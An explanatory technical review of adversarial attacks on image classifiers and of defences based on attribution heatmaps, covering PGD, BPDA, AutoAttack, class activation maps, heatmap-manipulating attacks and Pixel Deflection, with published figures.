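# Attention maps, class activation features and attribution regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

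## What are adversarial examples and attribution maps?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the colour values of a picture and return a score for each possible class. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a classifier that had 84.19% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

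An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, it might show that the label "golden retriever" was based on the dog's head rather than the lawn. Researchers developed these maps to explain predictions. An attack that changes a prediction often changes the heatmap too, and since at least 2018 researchers have tried to use that link to defend against attacks. Judging whether such a defence works requires knowing what the attacker is allowed to do.

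### The attacker's budget and knowledge

Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ for which

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $\infty$ means that it caps the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may raise or lower the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. An image from CIFAR-10, a popular test set of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values that the attacker can change. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 has 150,528. Some papers instead cap the overall Euclidean length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm). A patch attack has no per-pixel limit but must stay inside a small region.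 A targeted attack must also make the model return a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the model's outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the same adversarial examples also fool the target. A static attack computes adversarial examples on the undefended model and then applies them to the defended one. An adaptive attack takes full account of the defence and targets the whole system, including any steps that clean the input.

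Papers have often blurred these settings. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) point out that many "white-box" results assume an attacker who sees the classifier but does not know there is a defence in front of it. They call this an oblivious attack, which is the same as a static one. Carlini had helped define that setting only as an example of an extremely weak attacker, and he and Athalye consider security against it close to worthless, since any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. They note that even in the black-box setting, the attacker knows the defence exists and lacks only its parameters.

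### How attacks find the change

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search method. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the number that training minimises. For classifiers it is nearly always the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, so the method is gradient ascent despite its name. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$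 from the original or outside the valid brightness range.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated robustness tester, gives typical settings of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a step size of 2/255 and 100 steps. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps, but the attack continues because the best direction for each value changes as the others change. The number in a name such as PGD-20 or PGD-100 is the number of steps.

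The sign comes from a short calculation. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly $L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. Under a cap on each entry of $\delta$, the best choice sets every entry to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to match the sign of the gradient, and the loss then rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This goes some way towards explaining how invisible changes can do so much harm: each contributes very little, but an ImageNet picture has 150,528 of them. It is also the reason why some defences try to make the gradient small.

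PGD needs a gradient, and some defences do not supply one. Suppose a cleaning step $g$ processes the image before the classifier $f$ receives it. If $g$ rounds values or swaps pixels around, its derivative is zero or undefined, and the chain rule breaks at that point. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets around the break. The attacker runs the real $g$ in the forward direction, but on the way back substitutes the derivative of a smooth function that behaves roughly like $g$. A cleaning step is supposed to return a picture close to the one it received, so the identity function will often do:

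$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\,\big|_{z = g(x)} .$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a method called MeanSparse, which adds an extra operator to a network that scores 73.71% under attack on CIFAR-10 without it. The standard test measured 75.28% with the operator added, but BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

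Gradient masking is the general name for this kind of illusory robustness, where the defence makes gradients useless to the attack without making the model stable. Causes include non-differentiable steps, randomness and functions so flat that the gradient vanishes. The adversarial examples still exist, and other methods find them. One sign of gradient masking is that an attack computed on a different model succeeds where attacks on the defended model fail. Another RobustBench entry, which adds a neural differential equation to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, scored 71.28% on the standard test. When evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the original network, its score dropped to 64.20%.

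In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to keep such cases out through their entry rules. A defence must in general have non-zero gradients, and it must classify inputs without randomness or an optimisation loop. These rules exclude many methods that clean the input, so those methods have no common leaderboard and readers must judge each evaluation separately.

The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a different loss aimed at particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all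 four attacks.

Running AutoAttack's four attacks together matters because a single attack can badly overstate a model's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence called MID. Its accuracy was 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under either version of PGD, but 0% under all four together. Croce and colleagues show a smaller gap for a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, which scores 58% under a plain PGD attack and 52% under just two of AutoAttack's components. That gap is only three of 50 images, but it is in the usual direction. AutoAttack is still a fixed test, and the MeanSparse case shows that an attack fitted to the defence can find more adversarial examples.

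### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence so far is to train on attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write adversarial training as a problem with one optimisation inside another, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and in practice a few PGD steps solve it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that come out. The attack has to run afresh for every batch, because changes that fooled yesterday's weights may do nothing to today's. A common variant, TRADES, keeps the usual loss on the clean image and adds a penalty on how far the predictions drift when the image comes under attack.

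Adversarial training is slow. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed a version with three PGD steps at 2.94 seconds per batch, against 0.75 seconds for normal training on the same hardware. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench trail undefended versions of their own architectures by 8.5 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the average gap is 7.6 points, though more than half of those comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one. These two drawbacks explain much of the interest in heatmap penalties, some of which may need less compute.

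### Four kinds of heatmap

The class activation map, or CAM, comes from convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called channels, each responding to some kind of visual pattern. For class $c$ the map is

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y).$$

In this formula, unlike the earlier ones, $(x,y)$ is a position on the grid. The value of channel $k$ at that position in the last convolutional layer is $f_k(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The method needs a network that averages each channel over the grid and then applies a single linear layer. Apart from a constant, the class score is then exactly the average of $M_c$ over all positions, so the map shows how much each position contributes to the score.

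The CAM is coarse and loses information when it sums the features, which matters for defences. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, ends in a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth heatmaps in papers are enlargements of 49 numbers. The class activation features are the terms $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ before summing, which in ResNet-50 means 2,048 channels on that same grid. Very different sets of features can add up to the same map, so restoring the features after an attack is a stricter goal than restoring the heatmap.

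Grad-CAM removes the restriction on architecture by taking the channel weights from gradients. With $S_c$ as the score for class $c$ and $Z$ as the number of grid positions,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad M_c^{\text{Grad}}(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only evidence in favour of the class. On a network that already has the averaging layer, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor, so the two methods give the same map, up to that factor, except where the maximum sets negative values to zero.

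The input gradient is the derivative of a class score, $\nabla_x S_c$, or of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, with respect to each colour value of each pixel, rather than to the internal channels. It has the full resolution of the image and takes one backward pass to compute. PGD uses the input gradient to increase the loss, so this heatmap is more directly related to the attack than any of the others.

A gradient only describes what happens right next to the input, however. Consider a model with a single input and the output $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, as if the input had no influence, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the input went to 0. Integrated gradients fix this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$, often a black image, to the actual input:

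$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + a(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da .$$

In the example, with $b = 0$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. That is exactly the change in output, and it is no accident. The attributions always satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(b),$$

a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line. The price is computing time, since software replaces the integral with a sum over dozens or hundreds of points, each of which needs its own gradient.

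### Three meanings of "attention"

Papers on these defences use the word "attention" for three different things, and their titles rarely make clear which one they mean. In work on convolutional networks, it usually means a Grad-CAM heatmap or something similar.

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information across them, so attention is part of its computation. The network multiplies the patch representations by learned matrices to get queries $Q$ and keys $K$. The weights $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of each key, determine how much each patch draws on every other. The theory in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) concerns this kind of attention, and the training it analyses updates only the matrices for queries, keys and values.

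For models that handle both images and text, attention can mean image-text similarity. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes how CLIP, the best known of these models, classifies an image by turning it and a caption for each class into vectors, then picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Comparing the caption with each patch of the image, instead of with the whole image, gives a heatmap of where the image matches the words.

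Changing the attention weights inside a transformer changes its prediction. A Grad-CAM heatmap, however, is computed after the prediction, so editing it has no effect on the prediction unless the defence feeds the edited heatmap back into the input or into training.

### Two families of defence

Defences based on heatmaps either purify the data or change how the network is trained. Purification cleans the input, or the features that the network computes from it, and can leave the classifier unchanged. Some purifiers use a heatmap to decide which regions to blur, replace or cover, while others are second networks trained to restore the class activation features that the attack disturbed. Defences that change the training add a penalty to the loss, giving $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ might measure the size of the input gradient or the distance between the heatmaps of a clean and an attacked image,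 and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A purifier is an extra component that the attacker has to differentiate through, and it may mask the gradients. Training with a penalty usually produces an ordinary network that PGD and AutoAttack can test directly, although training can also make a network's gradients uninformative.

### What counts as a good result

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The best adversarially trained models are the natural comparison for any robust accuracy reported in this field. All the figures below come from AutoAttack.

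| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top leaderboard entry, a large WideResNet | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top downloadable model, a Swin-L transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% | Croce and colleagues |
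| ImageNet, 4/255 | One-billion-parameter vision transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, and higher figures have been reported elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.76% on clean images. Bunzel gives 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record, but that is the MeanSparse score from before BPDA was applied. The ImageNet result from Wang and colleagues required training on more than a billion web images, so a method trained on ImageNet alone is more fairly compared with a figure near 60%. If a heatmap defence reports 85% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ten points above the best adversarially trained networks, the first explanation to check is a weak attack.

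Differences of two or three percentage points between papers may mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L network at 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, while RobustBench lists the same network at 59.56% on 5,000.

Robust accuracy also covers only the changes that the budget allows. When Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 images, an undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training did, however, help on average across their full set of corruptions. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched an individual person's choice 67.3%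 of the time, whereas people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

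## Do attacks really move a model's heatmap?

Defences built on heatmaps start from the observation that the heatmap tends to change when an attack changes a network's prediction. Some papers go further and treat the change in the heatmap as the cause of the wrong prediction. Li, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching*, write that attention "gets diverted and subsequently induces wrong prediction". Their evidence is a set of example pictures. In one, the convolutional network VGG-16 labels a barracouta a sea snake after the attack, and the heatmap has moved off the fish. The observation holds on average, but the causal claim is much weaker, because attackers can change either the label or the heatmap without changing the other.

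### How far heatmaps move

The largest measurement comes from Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*. They ran InceptionV3, another convolutional network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and kept the 38,245 that it classified correctly. They attacked each of these images in a single step, moving every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours the class with the lowest predicted probability. This changed the predicted label for 74.1% of the images.

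For each image, they compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after the attack. InceptionV3 gives an 8 × 8 grid, and they kept the highest-scoring cells of each map. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Cells kept (of 64) | Overlap when the attack succeeded | Overlap when it failed | Overlap expected by chance |
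|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

The last column, added here for comparison, is calculated for two random sets of cells. An overlap of 0.393 corresponds to about 2.8 shared cells out of five, and 0.574 to about 3.6. So a successful attack usually leaves more than half of the hottest cells in place. A failed attack also moves some of them, and the two averages differ by less than one cell.

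Wu and colleagues checked the result with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output. Using the eight most important image regions, the overlap was again lower for successful attacks (0.138) than for failed ones (0.212). Both figures are low, but LIME is unstable even without an attack. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that, in a test on handwritten digits, slight random noise changed LIME's explanations greatly but barely changed the predicted probability.

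Random noise moves Grad-CAM heatmaps too. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) attacked VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures and compared each adversarial change with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. The adversarial changes moved the heatmaps more than the noise did, and the noise seldom changed the label. However, stronger attacks did not always move the heatmaps more. The heatmaps moved further when the adversarial change was scaled down to a quarter of its size than when it was doubled or quadrupled. Tan and colleagues tried to detect attacks by setting a threshold on how far the heatmap moved and found this unreliable.

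Some attacks, however, hardly move the heatmap. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) presents a robustly trained network for learning classes from a few examples. In the heatmaps it shows, the highlighted area stays on roughly the same part of the object as the attack budget rises from 0.05 to 0.15 of the brightness range, although accuracy falls. This evidence, like the evidence for drifting heatmaps, consists of a few selected pictures.

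### Heatmaps that miss the object

*Attention, Please!* also reports that attacks tended to succeed more often when the heatmap before the attack matched the object's location poorly. Wu and colleagues thresholded each heatmap so that its hot area was the same size as the box ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object, then measured how much the two overlapped. The average overlap was 0.647 for images where the attack succeeded and 0.701 for those where it failed. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 images with an overlap below 0.5, against 74.1% of all images.

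The difference is real in so large a sample, but modest. The figures imply that the attack also fooled about 72.5% of the images whose heatmaps fitted the box better, so a well-placed heatmap gave little protection. "Missed the object" is also too strong for the other group. When the hot area and the box are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the hot area lies inside the box, so many of these heatmaps were partly on the object. The comparison also shows only a correlation. Small or cluttered objects may be harder to localise and also make a picture easier to attack.

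### Does more movement mean more errors?

If moving the heatmap caused the error, an attack that deliberately moved it should do better. Wu and colleagues built one as a companion to their training method. Their attack subtracts a second term from the loss that it minimises:

$$L(f(x'), y_{LL}) - \sigma\,\big\|A(x) - g(x')\big\|_1 .$$

The first part pushes the image towards the least likely class $y_{LL}$. In the second, $A(x)$ is a mask of the clean image's hot area, $g(x')$ is the attacked image's heatmap, and $\sigma$ weights the distance between them. With a budget of 4/255 and three steps, plain PGD left 13.6% of the images correctly classified, and adding the heatmap term lowered this to 10.8%. Adding it to a repeated version of the one-step attack lowered accuracy from 3.8% to 3.3%.

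The small gain is weak evidence about the cause. A three-step attack is weak, and stronger ones reduce the accuracy of undefended ImageNet classifiers to zero at a quarter of that perturbation budget. Adding the heatmap term may only have exposed errors that a few more steps of ordinary PGD would have found.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied the features behind the heatmap to motivate a denoiser in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*. They ran three attacks against a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 and measured the Euclidean distance between the class activation features of the clean and attacked images. The share of images fooled rose with that distance. They conclude that disrupting these features directly affects whether the attack succeeds.

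Part of this relationship comes from how the features are defined. Their class activation features are the network's last convolutional channels multiplied by the weights of the *predicted* class. When the label changes, the weights change too, which adds distance even if the channels have barely moved. A stronger attack would probably also increase both quantities, whether or not one causes the other.

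Heatmaps have the same problem, since researchers usually draw them for whichever class the network predicts. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the class activation map, shows that the effect can be large even without an attack. For one unchanged photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. An attack that changed the prediction from "dome" to "palace" would appear to shift the network's attention down the building, even if neither class's map had changed.

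Wu and colleagues describe the heatmap as support for the network's most confident output, which is the wrong class after a successful attack. If they drew the attacked maps for that class, the change of class accounts for some of the gap between 0.393 and 0.574. Some recent papers still draw maps for the wrong class. *STROKE* (2026), which presents an attack that covers small parts of a picture, reports that heatmaps often shift away from the object, but draws the map of the attacked picture for the adversarial prediction. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) also draws its maps for the attacker's target class, and warns that they do not establish causal contribution. A fair comparison would draw both maps for the same class.

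### What a change of label requires

In a network with average pooling, such as ResNet-50, a class score is the average of its class activation map plus a constant. The constant does not depend on the image, so an attack that changes the score must change the average of the map by the same amount:

$$\Delta S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \Delta M_c(x,y).$$

Nothing in this equation says where on the grid the change has to happen. Take a 2 × 2 grid, two classes and constants of zero. Before the attack, the maps for the true class and its rival are

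$$M_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{rival}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are the averages, 1.0 and 0.5, so the network is right. The attack changes the maps to

$$M'_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M'_{\text{rival}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the scores are 0.5 and 0.7, and the label flips. Software normally rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so that its highest value is 1. After rescaling, all four maps are identical, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In a photograph, the highlighted region could be a dog's head that the network first uses as evidence for a golden retriever and then for a spaniel.

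Grad-CAM can hide even more because it sets negative values to zero. Evidence against the true class can grow in the background and lower the score without changing the visible map.

The reverse is just as easy. Add 8 to the bottom right corner of both original maps:

$$M''_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M''_{\text{rival}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

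The peak of each heatmap moves to the opposite corner. Both scores rise by 2, to 3.0 and 2.5, so the gap between them stays at 0.5. Softmax, the final step of a classifier, computes probabilities from only the differences between scores, so the prediction and its confidence do not change.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, identify this dependence on differences as a weakness of ordinary class activation maps. Someone who controls the training can exploit it, and the paper shows this by fine-tuning networks so that their maps highlight the borders of the image while their accuracy is kept. They propose mapping the difference between one class's score and its competitors' scores instead. In the 2 × 2 case, the difference map for the true class has 2 in the top left corner before the attack and −0.8 after it. With equal constants, the average of that map is the margin between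 the two classes, so an attack that flips the prediction must reverse the average's sign. But if the software redraws the map for the newly predicted class and rescales it, the picture again looks the same.

### Moving the heatmap but not the label

These separations also occur in real networks under small changes to the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes that keep an image's label but give it a very different heatmap. Their attack resembles PGD, except that each step increases the difference between the original and new heatmaps instead of the classification loss. It returns the image whose heatmap changed most among those that kept the original label.

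The experiments used 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures and a small network called SqueezeNet, with heatmaps from input gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. One version of the attack reduces the importance of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both changed the maps far more than random noise did, without changing the label or significantly affecting confidence. A third version moves the importance to a chosen region. For a picture the network correctly labelled "trailer truck", it moved the heatmap to a cloud above the truck.

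When Ghorbani and colleagues added only random noise, raising or lowering each pixel by 8 on the 0–255 scale, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little. Pixel-level maps are grainy, and the ranking of single pixels can change a great deal while the map looks similar to a person. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

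The explanation lies in the second derivatives. A small change $\delta$ alters the class score $S$ by about $\nabla S \cdot \delta$, but it alters the gradient heatmap by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can therefore look for a direction in which the score is nearly flat and its slope changes quickly. Take a model with two inputs and the score

$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 50x_2^2 .$$

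At the point $(1, 0)$ the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so only the first input seems to matter. Raising the second input by 0.01 changes the score to 1.005, but it changes the gradient to $(1, 1)$, which gives the two inputs equal importance. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the prediction and the direction that most changes the heatmap on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

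They also point out that each heatmap correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that this sensitivity can differ between two nearly identical pictures. A defence therefore cannot assume that a large change in a gradient heatmap indicates misclassification.

### Moving the label but not the heatmap

The opposite attack is a more direct threat to defences that look for displaced heatmaps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, search for a small change that minimises

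$$-\log f_t(x') + \lambda\,\big\|g(x') - m\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of a wrong class $t$ that the attacker has chosen, $g(x')$ is the heatmap of the attacked image, and $m$ is the heatmap that the attacker wants. Setting $m$ to the clean image's own map asks for a wrong label with an innocent-looking explanation. The attack first runs several hundred ordinary PGD steps to reach the wrong class, then brings in the heatmap term.

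The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, two networks and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Against ResNet-50 with class activation maps, the attack made the network predict the target class every time, as ordinary PGD did. The table gives the average per-pixel difference between the clean and attacked heatmaps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network and heatmap | Ordinary PGD | Attack that preserves the heatmap |
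|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| DenseNet-169, CAM | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, input gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Ordinary PGD moves the class activation map, but only as a side effect that the attacker can largely remove. The attack can also target a map other than the clean one. When Zhang and colleagues set a hot rectangle or circle at a random place as the target, the attack still reached the chosen class on every image. The resulting maps differed from the target shape by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.50 from the clean maps. In another test, the attack gave each image one wrong label and the heatmap of a picture from a different class, again with 100% success.

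Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the classifier and its explanation, because each heatmap describes only part of what the network computes and an attacker can use the rest. Consistent with this, examples built to preserve the input-gradient map changed the class activation map by 0.24, about as much as ordinary PGD did. A defender could check several heatmaps at once, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add all of them to the loss.

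Integrated gradients should be harder to hold still, and the reason is their completeness property. If both maps are for the same class and start from the same baseline, the difference between their totals equals the change in the model's output $F$. It follows that

$$\sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x') - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big| \ \ge\ \big|F(x') - F(x)\big| .$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this bound and note that it may be too loose to stop an attack. Positive and negative attributions cancel in the total, so the sum of their absolute values can be much larger than any change in probability. The change an attack must make to the map may then be a small fraction of that sum, spread over thousands of pixels. The same kind of bound holds for unscaled class activation maps, with the average in place of the sum, but it did not prevent the attack in the 2 × 2 example.

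An attack confined to a small patch can also change the predicted label without moving the heatmap onto the patch. In tests of *IAP* (2025), an attack with patches designed to be hard to see, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay outside the patch in more than half of the attacked images on every network.

It therefore matters whether a defence tries to restore the heatmap's appearance or the numbers behind it. A training penalty that compares rescaled heatmaps would be zero in the 2 × 2 case, even though the label flipped. The unscaled class activation features keep the information that rescaling discards, and restoring them exactly would restore the true class's score. Restoring them approximately helps only if the remaining error is too small to close the gap between the two highest scores.

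## Can a heatmap show which pixels to clean?

A defence can also use a heatmap just to decide which parts of an image to clean, without trying to restore the heatmap itself. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early method that replaces a few pixels, mostly in the background, and then smooths the image. A 2025 method instead cleans the highlighted region most heavily. Where researchers have isolated the heatmap's contribution, they have found that it adds little or nothing.

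### How Pixel Deflection works

Prakash and colleagues observed that classifiers tolerate small random disturbances well, and that swapping 1% of a clean image's pixels for nearby ones did not change its label. They also observed that the attacks they studied spread their changes over the whole picture, while the evidence for a class comes mostly from the object. A defence could therefore break up part of the attack by disturbing the background, with little risk to the correct label. Prakash and colleagues did not mask out the background completely, as an earlier defence had, because classifiers also use context, and most are less confident about an aeroplane without sky around it.

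To find the object, the defence needs a class activation map, but the top class of an attacked image is probably wrong. It therefore combines the maps of the five highest-scoring classes into a "robust activation map":

$$\widehat{M}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^i},$$

where $c_i$ is the class with the $i$-th highest score. Dividing by the largest value then puts the map on a scale from 0 to 1. Prakash and colleagues found that an attack usually changes the top class but leaves the rest of the top five in place. In 38% of cases the wrong class had been the network's second choice for the clean image. Many of ImageNet's classes are also close relatives, such as the Indian and the African elephant, and their maps should cover much the same part of a picture.

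The weights still favour the wrong class. They are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the top class gets 52% of the total weight, and a true class that has dropped to second place gets 26%. The attacks in the previous section could give the wrong class almost any map the attacker chose.

The defence then picks a pixel at random and reads its map value $v$. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and replaces the pixel if that number is above $v$, so

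$$P(\text{replace}) = 1 - v .$$

The new value comes from a random pixel in a small square around the old one. The defence repeats this 100 times. Suppose the object fills 20% of the picture and has a map value of 0.8 throughout, while the background has a value of 0.1. About 80 of the 100 picks land on the background, and the defence replaces 72 of them. The other 20 land on the object, and the defence replaces only 4 of them. Without the map, it would have replaced all 20.

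The swaps leave specks, which the last stage smooths. A wavelet transform describes the picture as a sum of small patterns of different sizes, positions and orientations, each with a coefficient $c$. The defence shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a threshold $T$:

$$Q(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,\ |c| - T).$$

With $T = 3$, a coefficient of 10 becomes 7 and a coefficient of 2 becomes 0, so faint patterns disappear while strong edges remain. The threshold for each group of coefficients is the assumed noise variance divided by the spread of the coefficients in that group, so it adapts to the image. The inverse transform then converts the coefficients back into an image for the classifier. Since the swaps are random, the defence can also process the image ten times and take the majority label.

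### Recovery rates and what the heatmap adds

Prakash and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, keeping only those that the network classified correctly before any attack. The table shows four of their seven conditions. FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for a very small change that flips the label.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | One run | Vote over ten runs |
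|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% |

All of these attacks were static. The defence did best against Carlini-Wagner, probably because that attack changes the image as little as possible, leaving it just over the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance can push it back. Larger changes were harder to undo. Accuracy with ten runs fell from 81.5% to 70.4% when the FGSM perturbation was a little over twice as large. Prakash and colleagues did not test PGD, saying that it does not scale well to large images.

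They also measured what each part of the defence adds. The figures below are the share of misclassified adversarial images that return to the correct label.

| Attack | Pixel swaps alone | Swaps guided by the map | Guided swaps and wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| Repeated FGSM | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| DeepFool | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.948 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.931 | 0.952 | 0.981 |

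Random swaps account for most of the recovery. The map raises recovery by 1 to 3 percentage points under three attacks and lowers it slightly under DeepFool. The wavelet step adds more than the map under three of the four attacks. If this comparison used the same pictures as the main test, the map recovered about 15 extra images under Carlini-Wagner and about seven under FGSM.

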